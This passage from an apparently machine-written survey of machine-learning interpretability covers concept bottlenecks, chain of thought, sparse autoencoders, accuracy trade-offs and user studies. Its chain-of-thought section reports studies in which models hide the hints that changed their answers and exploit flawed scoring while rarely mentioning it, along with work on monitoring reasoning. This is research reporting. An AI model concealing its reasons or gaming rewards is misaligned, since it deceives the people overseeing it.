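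Before training the network, Sun and colleagues correct the scores by setting a review's score to zero for every concept listed under the wrong class. This raised accuracy on the film reviews from 90.1% to 94.1%, close to the 94.6% of an ordinary network. But the correction uses the review's correct class to change its concept labels. If a favourable review complains about the acting, the network learns that "poor acting" is absent. The concept then partly means "this review is negative", which is a form of concept leakage.

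A model that writes text needs far more concepts than a classifier. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a bottleneck may discard information that none of its concepts covers. Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, therefore has both named and unnamed concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses a token, it splits its internal state h into three parts:

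h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the named concepts, each weighted by how active it is, and u is the same for the unnamed ones. ε is the remainder. Since the final layer is linear, the score of any token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y holds the final layer's weights for y. A reader can see exactly how many points a concept such as "smoking" added to the score of the word "flag".

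The parts add up exactly because the remainder is defined as h − k − u, so they would add up even if the concepts were meaningless. The share of the score that comes from named concepts matters more. The developers' measure of "concept contribution" counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it could be high even if nearly all of the contribution came from unnamed ones.

The concepts' names also need checking. In a small study, people saw words typical of the text labelled with a concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and an incoherent one in 17%. On a five-point scale for how well a name fitted the words, names from a language model averaged 3.98 and names from other participants averaged 3.50. This supports the labels on the training text, but it doesn't show that the trained model uses each concept in the way its name suggests. To check that, the developers rely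 on another language model to judge whether the tokens a concept promotes match its name. None of this explains how the layers before the split computed h, and the developers don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text that a language model produces on the way to its answer. It is part of the model's output, so reading it does not show the computation that produced it. A path through a decision tree does show the computation, because the path is part of the model's structure. A chain of thought still seems to be an explanation straight from the learned model, since the same weights produce both the chain and the answer.

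The chain does affect the answer, because the model takes its own earlier tokens as input. But it still has the prompt as input too. The answer depends on the prompt only through the chain if

P(answer | prompt, chain) = P(answer | chain)

and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this. Even if it were true, something in the prompt could have influenced the chain without appearing in it.

Training can also favour convincing explanations over faithful ones. Madsen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that models learn to explain themselves from what people think an explanation should look like, and those people don't know how the models work. Suppose a language model follows the rule in the running example and flags patient 111 for high blood pressure and smoking. It could write that it flagged the patient for smoking and taking blood-pressure medication. This reason fits every record and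 might well convince a doctor, but it is only a justification, because the model didn't base its decision on medication.

Researchers at Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Training that rewarded correct answers made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

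In another experiment, the researchers trained models on six tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These results are persuasive because the researchers planted the cause themselves and so knew what a complete explanation would include. However, a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used hints that took several steps to work out, and the chain of thought nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. A chain of thought is probably most informative when the model can't solve the problem without it.

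OpenAI measures monitorability, or how well someone can use a model's chain of thought to predict a property of its behaviour, such as whether a hint changed the answer. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a chain can be enough to predict that property even if it misdescribes much of the computation. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that chains were much more informative than actions and final answers alone, and that longer chains were usually more informative.

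### Attribution to the prompt

Feature analysis for a language model scores the words, sentences or passages of the prompt. Rationales, the selected pieces of text discussed earlier, are one version. A simpler one removes part i of the prompt x and measures how much the score of an output token y changes:

αᵢ = score(y | x) − score(y | x without part i)

Madsen and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends job applicants. If the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" is important to the program's recommendation, people can identify a possible bias without knowing the sex of every applicant.

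Removing one part of a prompt at a time can miss repeated information. Suppose a prompt describes a patient with high blood pressure as a smoker and later mentions twenty cigarettes a day. A model that follows the example rule would still flag the patient if only one of these phrases were removed, so each phrase scores zero, even though removing both would change the answer. A tool can test combinations of phrases, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the prompt.

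Longer answers cause another problem. If a chain of thought ends with "so the patient should be flagged", the final word "flag" depends mainly on that sentence. A tool that leaves the chain in place will attribute little of the answer to the prompt, even if one phrase in the prompt led to the whole argument. To detect that phrase's influence, the tool has to remove it and let the model write a new chain.

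The dispute over absent features also applies to language models, since a prompt with missing words may be unlike anything the model was trained on. Steerling-8B reduces this problem because it is trained to predict random tokens hidden by a mask, so it learns to treat the mask as a sign of missing information.

Even so, the scores can be surprising. Suppose someone trains a model on the four recorded kinds of patient, using masks. For patient 111, the model can infer high blood pressure from the medication, and hiding either one leaves the probability of a flag at 1. Hiding smoking lowers the probability to 0.5. The scores for blood pressure, smoking and medication are then 0, 0.5 and 0. They are correct for this model, but a reader could easily conclude that blood pressure is irrelevant.

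Steerling's own scores use integrated gradients, with the mask as the reference. According to Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, the path from the mask to the actual token runs through states the model was trained on. This claim seems too strong, because the model was trained on masks and whole tokens, not on the blends of the two along the path.

### Sparse autoencoders

In research on the inside of neural networks, "feature" usually means a learned direction rather than an input field. At each layer and position in the text, the network has a long list of numbers, h, called its activation. A direction v is a list of the same length, and its activity is

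a = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d

Blood pressure is an input feature in the running example. An internal feature might be a direction that becomes active whenever a text is about heart disease, whatever words the text uses.

A single neuron rarely corresponds to a single idea. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) explain that a network tends to represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, so one neuron helps represent several unrelated ideas.

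A sparse autoencoder is a separate tool that tries to untangle these ideas. It is a small network, trained on the activations of a finished model, that converts each activation into a much longer list z and back again:

z = max(0, Eh + b)
ĥ = Dz + c

Training chooses the matrices E and D and the constants b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is the same kind of penalty as in the lasso, which leaves most entries of z at zero. Each column of D is one internal feature, which a person or a language model names by looking at the texts in which it is active. One published set of features for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 per layer, 32 times the length of h.

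The best evidence for feature analysis comes from changing the features. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model. When they increased its activity, the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. This shows that the feature can affect the output, which a convincing name for it would not show on its own.

There is also evidence that the features may belong to the autoencoder rather than the model. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the model's activations, and a direction that helps with this may not be one the model uses in its computation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues cite results by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) that autoencoders with different random starting points find different features. Random baselines also did as well as fully trained autoencoders on two kinds of test, one of which involved changing the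 model's behaviour. Guide Labs has an interest in this criticism because it offers an alternative, but the results are a serious problem for anyone who treats a set of features as the list of a model's concepts.

Circuits built from such features can also be too large for anyone to follow, even if each feature has a clear name. According to Gao and colleagues, one earlier method needed circuits with thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections.

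### Models that describe activations

An explainer model is a language model trained to describe a network's internal activity in words. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) inserted an internal feature of a target model into the explainer's input as if it were a token, and asked the explainer what kind of text activates that feature. They trained the explainer on existing descriptions of features from a sparse autoencoder.

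They also tested whether a model explains itself better than other models do, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model to be explained. In the table, the first score is a language model's rating of how closely the descriptions matched existing ones for features left out of training. The second is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the real activity of a complete activation and the activity predicted from its description.

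| Explainer | Match for new features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a randomly initialised link | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a link trained beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
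| Llama-3.1-8B without explanation training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The link translates the target's activations into the larger model's format. Every trained explainer described new features better than a simple method that reuses the description of the most similar known feature, so the explainers had learned more than a list of known descriptions. But on complete activations, which differ from the features used in training, Qwen and the 70B model did worse than the simple method. An outside explainer can therefore do well on its test set and still be unreliable on the activations a user cares about.

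The target model explained itself much better than Qwen explained it, and needed less training to do so. With 0.8% of the data, the target reached 71% of its final rating for new features, while Qwen reached 35%. But the earlier Llama model explained the target just as well as the target did, so the advantage seems to come from similar internal representations, which closely related models can share.

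An explainer trained on labels from a sparse autoencoder can learn the labels' mistakes, much as an amortized explainer can copy the mistakes of a slow tool. The original labels contained some mistakes, since the target's descriptions of new features predicted the features' activity slightly better than the labels did.

### Self-explanation and outside explanation

In two other experiments, Li and colleagues obtained the correct answers by running the target model, Qwen3-8B. The explainers were Qwen3-8B itself and Llama-3.1-8B.

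In the first task, the researchers replaced part of Qwen's activity on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with its activity on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether Qwen's output would change and, if so, to what. In the second task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" after a multiple-choice question and asked the explainer what would happen to Qwen's answer if the hint were removed.

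| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Replaced activity, fully correct | Removed hint, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that about half of the answers changed. Models' failure to report hints in their chains of thought can therefore be corrected at least partly.

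Introspection may not explain the large gap between Qwen and Llama in the hint experiment. A copy of Qwen can answer the question without the hint and assume that the original would answer the same way, while Llama has to learn Qwen's habits from examples. The explainer also had an easier task than a model writing a chain of thought, because the question named the hint. A user who doesn't suspect a particular influence wouldn't know to ask about it.

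Li and colleagues trained a copy of the target model and left the target unchanged, so the two networks ended up with different weights. This means the method is also not self-explanation in the strict sense. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against experiments on the model when much depends on them.

### Whether the three classes still apply

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), Madsen and colleagues argue that researchers should look beyond the usual division into built-in and post-hoc explanations. Their examples of built-in explanations that cover only part of a network include attention and neural module networks. A neural module network may answer a question through a readable series of steps, such as finding some numbers, filtering them and taking the largest, but each step is a black box. Researchers keep proposing new post-hoc methods that others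 then discredit. Since these methods come without guarantees, nobody could be sure of recognising a faithful one.

Madsen and colleagues nevertheless think each side is partly right. It is unreasonable to expect good explanations from a model that nobody designed to be explained, but general-purpose networks are too useful to give up. They describe three ways to keep such a network and train it with explanations in mind:

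- Train the model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful, as ExpO does for LIME.
- Train the model on partly hidden inputs, so that removing words becomes a fair test, and then search for the explanation that does best on it.
- Train the model to produce an explanation along with its answer.

They were most cautious about the last idea because they knew of no way to make such explanations faithful. The hint experiment by Li and colleagues partly addresses this problem, but only for questions whose correct answers researchers can obtain by running the model. The second idea has also advanced with Steerling-8B, whose developers include the first author of the 2024 paper. This model uses hidden inputs throughout its training, but combines them with a built-in bottleneck.

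The argument is convincing as advice about faithfulness, because training can determine whether an explanation is good. But it doesn't replace a classification by source, since explanations of a model trained to suit LIME still come from LIME. All the methods in this section fit into the three classes, although some less neatly than others.

| Method | Source | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Learned model | Can also serve as a tool for explaining a dense model |
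| Concept bottleneck | Learned model | Only the last step is readable |
| Chain of thought | Learned model | It is output, not structure |
| Attribution to the prompt | Feature analysis | A separate tool usually calculates the scores |
| Sparse autoencoder | Separate tool | Its features are directions, not input features |
| Explainer model | Separate tool | It may begin as a copy of the target |

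Chain of thought fits the three-source classification worst. Rosenfeld and Richardson rated explanations from the learned model as highly faithful because they had readable structures in mind. That rating doesn't apply to text the model writes, so this class needs to be split into explanations read from the model's structure and the model's descriptions of itself.

Weight-sparse transformers can belong to either of two classes, depending on how they are used. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with simple maps, called bridges, that translate activity between them. In this use, the sparse model is a surrogate that imitates the dense model's internal activity as well as its output. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely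 to produce a single mark after a double one. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers, so it is unclear whether bridges would work for a large language model.

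## What a readable model costs in accuracy, and how explanations are scored

Making a language model readable takes far more computing, as with weight-sparse transformers. For tabular data, the main dispute is whether a readable model has to be less accurate.

Rosenfeld and Richardson think that more readable models are often less accurate. A chart in their survey plots accuracy against explicitness and presents the trade-off as typical. Decision trees are among the most explicit models. Deep neural networks, support vector machines and large collections of models are hard to read, but designers choose them because they are exceptionally accurate on some problems. The chart draws on earlier work, and Rosenfeld and Richardson warn that it may be over-simplified and may change as algorithms improve. They also point out that a tree with hundreds of nodes is often more accurate than a small one,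 so the trade-off can occur within a single kind of model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues drew a similar chart in the same year and called it tentative.

### Rudin's reply

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about tables whose features mean something to people, such as age or the number of previous arrests. She argues that on such data, neural networks and boosted trees (large collections of small trees that correct one another's errors) are often no more accurate than logistic regression or a rule list. She criticises a well-known chart of the trade-off from DARPA, the American defence research agency, because it isn't based on data and its axes have no units.

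Her best evidence is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting problems in the data and training again, and a benchmark with a fixed dataset can't measure that gain. Their most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features.

A better-known example is weaker evidence. Rudin presents a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for:

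- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences;
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. But Rudin explains that experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm, and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a secret model can be needlessly long, but it doesn't test a complex learned model. Rudin also cites more relevant research, in which standard and readable learners were about equally accurate at predicting reoffending.

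People are more likely to make a mistake when filling in a long questionnaire, and benchmarks don't account for this. If people get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

### Many models with almost the same accuracy

One reason to expect an accurate readable model is that a dataset usually allows many models of nearly equal accuracy. If h* is the most accurate model, these are all the models h for which

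error(h) ≤ error(h*) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read.

In the running example, there are 256 possible rules for turning three yes-or-no input features into a yes-or-no answer. Sixteen of them are right for every recorded patient, because four of the eight feature combinations never occur in the records and a rule can give either answer for each of those. One of the sixteen is "A and B". Another takes much longer to state and also flags non-smokers who have untreated high blood pressure or who take the medication for some other reason. Both are right for every recorded patient, so choosing the shorter rule loses no accuracy on the records.

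*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic example. The researchers trained 92 additive models of bicycle rentals, varying the number of input features, the number of pairwise terms, the detail of the curves and whether some curves could only rise or only fall. All 92 had comparable accuracy, although their plots ranged from simple to very detailed. The similar accuracy is not very surprising, because the researchers designed the settings to keep the most predictive input features in every model. The experiment does not show whether a black box would have been more accurate.

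Rosenberger and colleagues note that such sets are especially likely when the data is noisy. If chance largely determines who is arrested again, a complex model has little additional structure to find. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes when a complex model should be more accurate. The true relationship has to be complex, the records have to cover the range of each input feature well, and there must be enough of them to train the model.

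The argument is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when an odd number of 20 conditions hold, and all combinations are equally common. A decision tree can only guess until it has tested all 20, so any accurate tree needs over a million leaves. Yet the rule can be stated in one sentence, so whether an accurate readable model exists also depends on which forms of model the designer considers. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin co-wrote, says readers might find it "absolutely magical" that simple, accurate models exist for so many real datasets. Researchers have often found such models, but nobody has proved that they must exist.

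Even if a readable model exists, the learner still has to find it. Rudin writes the task for trees and rule lists as

minimise (share of training records misclassified) + λ · size(f)

where the size of the model f is, for example, its number of rules or leaves. With λ = 0.01, the learner accepts a one-point loss of training accuracy to make the model one rule shorter.

In the running example, the correct tree has three leaves and makes no errors. A tree that flags no one has one leaf and is wrong for 25% of the records. The learner chooses the correct tree if λ is below 0.125. Like the forward search described earlier, a program that adds one test at a time would stop before finding the correct tree. According to Rudin, such step-by-step methods might use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate. CORELS, the algorithm behind the three rules for predicting arrests, searches for the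 best possible list instead. It took less than a minute on the Florida data, but such problems are computationally hard in general.

### Sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of readable models. It tested nine methods for predicting numbers and seven for yes-or-no answers. Some methods appear in both groups, so there are twelve in total. Each method was tuned separately on each dataset, and ordinary decision trees were limited to a depth of six to keep them readable.

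Two of the newer methods, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) and symbolic regression, did particularly well. An EBM is an additive model with pairwise terms, like the GA²Ms described earlier. Symbolic regression searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data.

| | Regression (predicting a number) | Classification (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 137 | 79 |
| Most accurate | EBM, then symbolic regression | EBM, by a small margin |
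| Least accurate | Plain linear models among the lowest | Naive Bayes |
| Order of the other methods | Fairly clear | Mostly indistinguishable |
| Variation in difficulty predictable from properties of the dataset (R²) | 0.64 | 0.28 |

For regression, EBM had the best average rank, but its scores did not differ significantly from those of symbolic regression. Linear models did poorly when the relationship in the data was far from a straight line. Among readable models, a single weight per input feature is easier to read than a curve but often less accurate. However, shorter models were not always worse, since the lasso, which drops input features, was not significantly less accurate than ordinary linear regression.

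For classification, the choice of readable method mattered much less on average, but the best method varied by dataset. Billa and colleagues could not predict the best method from properties such as the number of records or how much the two classes overlapped. They advise analysts to try several methods.

The biggest drawback of readable models was longer training time. GOSDT, which searches for the best small tree, took about 100 times as long as an ordinary tree learner, but its trees had far fewer nodes and were only slightly less accurate. EBM and other flexible methods took 10 to 100 times as long as simpler ones. For many users, these ratios are less of a problem than they sound, because the limit for training a final model was five minutes on one processor core. Tuning took longer, with a limit of 100 minutes, and a company that retrains thousands of models every day might notice the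 difference.

Billa and colleagues tested no black boxes, so their results can't show how much accuracy a designer gives up by choosing a readable model. They also didn't compare how readable different kinds of model are. They count an EBM with dozens of curves and pairwise terms as readable, although few people could keep it all in mind.

### Comparisons that include black boxes

Billa and colleagues report that Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The study focused on additive models, and Rosenberger and colleagues cite it as evidence that these models can match black-box models on tabular data. Three of the study's six authors had earlier helped develop IGANN, an additive model whose curves come from neural networks, so independent confirmation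 would be useful.

Model settings can affect accuracy comparisons. IGANN could outperform EBM in the paper that introduced it, but Billa and colleagues found that EBM was often more accurate. They attribute the difference to the earlier test, which set EBM's number of pairwise terms to zero.

Other comparisons find that readable models lose only a little accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a test by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research. Single trees and rule lists, which are readable, were slightly less accurate than collections of trees, of which random forests were the best.

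*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), the broadest of these benchmarks, is less favourable to readable models. It selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and compared 16 kinds of model, including EBM, linear models and k-nearest neighbours. Neural networks and boosted trees took the first four places in the main ranking. On the 33 smaller datasets that suited it, the pretrained network TabPFNv2 led by a large margin.

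The ranking shows which models win most often, but not by how much. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. If a readable model were 0.1 percentage points less accurate than a black box on every dataset, it would lose every comparison and get a very low rating. A hospital would probably accept such a small drop in accuracy in exchange for a model its doctors could check.

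Still, TabArena makes it harder to rely on Rudin's 2019 comparisons, which predate pretrained models for tables. Miftachov and colleagues report that a later version, TabPFN-2.5, matches complex ensembles that take four hours to tune. TabArena has since added newer models, including TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026). A designer measuring how much accuracy a readable model loses on a small table should now include one of these models in the comparison. KernelICL is a partial exception to the trade-off between accuracy and readability, since only its last step is readable.

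All this evidence comes from tabular data and doesn't carry over to photographs, sound or long texts. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. She argues that image networks can include some readable steps without losing accuracy, but the prototype networks discussed earlier are only partly readable.

A dangerous model can also score well on test accuracy. TabArena, like most benchmarks, draws its training and test records from the same source. On such a benchmark, learning that asthma lowers the risk of death would raise the pneumonia model's accuracy, because the test records contain the same pattern, and the score would not reflect the benefit of noticing the pattern.

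### Rosenfeld's four scores

In 2021, Rosenfeld proposed scoring explanations by four quantities, D, R, F and S. He wanted measures that didn't depend on users' opinions, because people can be satisfied with an explanation that misrepresents the model.

**D** is the difference in performance between the black box and the best transparent model available:

D = P_b − P_t

Rosenfeld imagines a company whose black box detects cancer in medical images with 99.5% accuracy. If the best transparent model reaches 95.5%, the accuracy gap, D, is 0.04. If a model based on constructed features reaches 99%, the gap is 0.005. Rosenfeld also uses D for the smallest gap that would justify a black box, but separating the two is clearer. If the company decides in advance that a black box must be at least 0.01 more accurate, it can justify choosing the black box over the transparent model but not over the feature-based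 one.

A small difference in accuracy can mean a large proportional difference in errors. Per 1,000 images, the black box makes 5 errors, the feature-based model 10 and the transparent model 45. A gap of 4 percentage points would matter much less between models with 70% and 74% accuracy, so the acceptable gap depends on the task.

**R** penalises an explanation for its number of rules:

penalty = λ · max(size − c, 0)

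Here λ is the penalty for each additional rule and c is the number of rules exempt from it. With λ = 0.005 and one exempt rule, an explanation with five rules has a penalty of 4 × 0.005 = 0.02. If the first five rules are exempt, the penalty is zero. Rudin's formula has a similar penalty, but her learner uses it to choose a model, while Rosenfeld uses it to score an explanation.

The number of rules depends on how someone writes them. In the running example, the tree has three paths, so its penalty is 0.01 when one rule is exempt. The same model written as "If A = 1 and B = 1, flag; otherwise, no flag" has only two rules, so its penalty is 0.005. A rule with ten conditions also adds no more to the penalty than a rule with one.

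**F** applies the same formula to the number of input features. Rosenfeld suggests that about seven might be allowed without a penalty, based on an estimate of how many items people can keep in mind, but he wants further studies for each task. A constructed feature counts as one if the intended user understands it as well as an ordinary one. For example, an edge made of many pixels in an image could count as a single feature.

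**S** measures stability. The analyst repeats the procedure on slightly different samples and compares the explanations:

penalty = λ · (1 − similarity)

For lists of features, Rosenfeld suggests Jaccard similarity, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. If half the runs in the running example select "A and B" and the other half "B and C", the average similarity is about 0.67. Random pairs of the three input features would score 0.56, so the selection is less stable than 0.67 suggests. The measure by Nogueira and colleagues, which corrects for chance, gives only 0.24 in the same case.

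Rosenfeld also mentions the test in which researchers shuffle the training labels. An explanation fails this test if it stays similar after the shuffling, but Rosenfeld mistakenly writes that a lack of similarity shows that the explanation doesn't depend on the data.

Rosenfeld suggests combining the four scores but gives no formula. If the company subtracts the penalty for five rules from the transparent model's accuracy, it gets 95.5% − 2% = 93.5%. A different λ could change which model comes out best, and Rosenfeld leaves the values of λ and c largely to user studies. His scores therefore depend on research with people, although he proposed them partly because such research is hard to run and prone to confirmation bias.

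### A wrong explanation with a perfect score

None of the four scores directly measures whether an explanation gives the model's own reasons. D comes closest, but it compares how often two models are right. Two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes, just as the program and the radiologists in Rosenfeld's own example miss different cancers. He still treats a transparent model and a black box as equivalent when D is zero.

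D is also the same for any two explanations of the same black box, because it depends only on the black box and the best transparent alternative. This is true even for LIME and SHAP explanations that might lead a doctor to opposite decisions about one patient.

The surrogate tree from the running example tests medication (C) and smoking (B), while the model uses high blood pressure (A) and smoking. This wrong explanation can still do well on every score, assuming the program that trains each tree always breaks the tie between A and C the same way.

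| Measure | Tree with the model's own logic (A and B) | Surrogate tree (C and B) |
|---|---|---|
| D, gap in accuracy on the records | 0 | 0 |
| R, number of paths | 3 | 3 |
| F, number of input features | 2 | 2 |
| S, similarity of selected features between samples | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement with the model on all eight combinations | 100% | 75% |

Only the last row, which isn't one of Rosenfeld's scores, reveals the difference.

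Rudin describes a real dispute of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to explain COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that imitates COMPAS could use race even if COMPAS doesn't. She argues only that the imitation can't show whether COMPAS uses race, not that COMPAS ignores it. A short, stable and accurate imitation would score well on all four measures without answering that question.

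Rosenfeld's scores have not become a standard. Billa and colleagues count non-zero coefficients in linear models and nodes in trees, which is close to his F and R, but they don't cite his paper. They write that there is still no universally accepted, objective measure of interpretability. They also note that decision trees rated low for interpretability under Kruschel and colleagues' criteria, which few researchers would expect. Billa and colleagues compare a model's size only with the sizes of similar models, because there is no obvious way to decide how many curves are as easy to read as a tree with ten leaves.

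## What users, experts and regulators get from each source

Researchers can also evaluate explanations by measuring what people do with them. The result depends on the task, which might be predicting the model's answer, deciding when to overrule it, finding a fault in the model or challenging a decision. Few experiments compare the three sources directly. Most compare an explanation with no explanation, or one format with another.

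### A visible model of apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its prediction alone or the prediction and the coefficients. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost all of them, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

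In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated

simulation error = |m − g|
deviation = |m − p|

where m is the model's prediction, g is the participant's guess at that prediction and p is the participant's own estimate of the price.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the most accurate at guessing what it would predict. However, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where its predictions were more accurate than the participants' own estimates.

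Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at catching a large mistake by the model. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. Participants who could see this coefficient stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who couldn't.

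The second experiment scaled the prices down to typical American ones and had much the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices. A model with eight coefficients is small by most standards, so even a model that counts as transparent may be too complex for an untrained reader.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference in catching mistakes disappeared. In the fourth, it returned, except among participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. They also considered that people who could calculate the model's inflated prediction might stick to that number. Distraction is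 the more likely cause, because the difference appeared in the fourth experiment even though participants weren't asked to guess the model's prediction.

These experiments compare showing laypeople a readable model with hiding it from them, so they measure what laypeople gain from the learned model. They don't show that a chart from a separate tool would have helped them more.

### Scores from different sources in the same chart

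*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) comes closest to a direct comparison of sources. Its 796 participants saw bar charts of feature scores for models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings. The scores were the coefficients of a lasso or of ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on squared coefficients), SHAP values, or random numbers. The charts looked identical, so participants couldn't tell where the scores came from.

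Each participant saw explanations of two models and had to choose the one that would be more accurate on New York listings. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was the right choice. The data came in two versions, a dense one with 19 numeric features and a sparse one with eight more.

| Source of the scores | Correct choices, dense data | Correct choices, sparse data |
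|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge coefficients (learned model) | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso coefficients (learned model) | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP (separate tool) | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People shown random scores, which contain no information, still chose correctly 60.2% of the time on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suggest that they ignored the scores and picked the model with the lower error displayed beside the chart, which was the right choice for six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones. The sensible benchmark for the sparse data is therefore about 60%. Compared with that, SHAP helped somewhat and the ridge coefficients led to worse choices. On the dense data, accuracy with every kind of score was within about six percentage points of accuracy with random scores.

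The experiment gives no reason to think that either source is generally better for this task. The comparison is imperfect because the ridge and lasso coefficients each described their own regression, so the models differed as well as the scores. It is also unclear why anyone should be able to recognise an accurate model from its feature scores. To do so, a novice would have to know which features affect rents in New York.

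### Heatmaps and prototypes

For image classifiers, a heatmap can come from a separate tool or from the network's own calculation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of heatmap and two prototype networks in 19 small studies with 950 people in total. GradCAM is a separate tool that marks the regions that contributed to an ordinary network's prediction. BagNet is a network that scores small regions of the image and adds up the scores for each class, so its heatmap shows the scores used to make the prediction. The prototype networks were ProtoPNet, from *This Looks Like That*, and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

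In the main task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and four possible classes, each with an explanation but no name. They chose the class they thought was correct. In another task, they saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right.

| Method | Source | Chose the correct class, network right | Chose the correct class, network wrong | Wrong predictions that people accepted |
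|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Separate tool | 71.2% | 26.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Learned model | 45.6% | 32.0% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Learned model | 54.5% | Not tested | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | Learned model | 33.8% | Not tested | 62.8% |

GradCAM was clearly the most helpful method when the network was right, but when the network was wrong, people with GradCAM did no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. People checking a classifier need help most when it is wrong. In the second task, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method.

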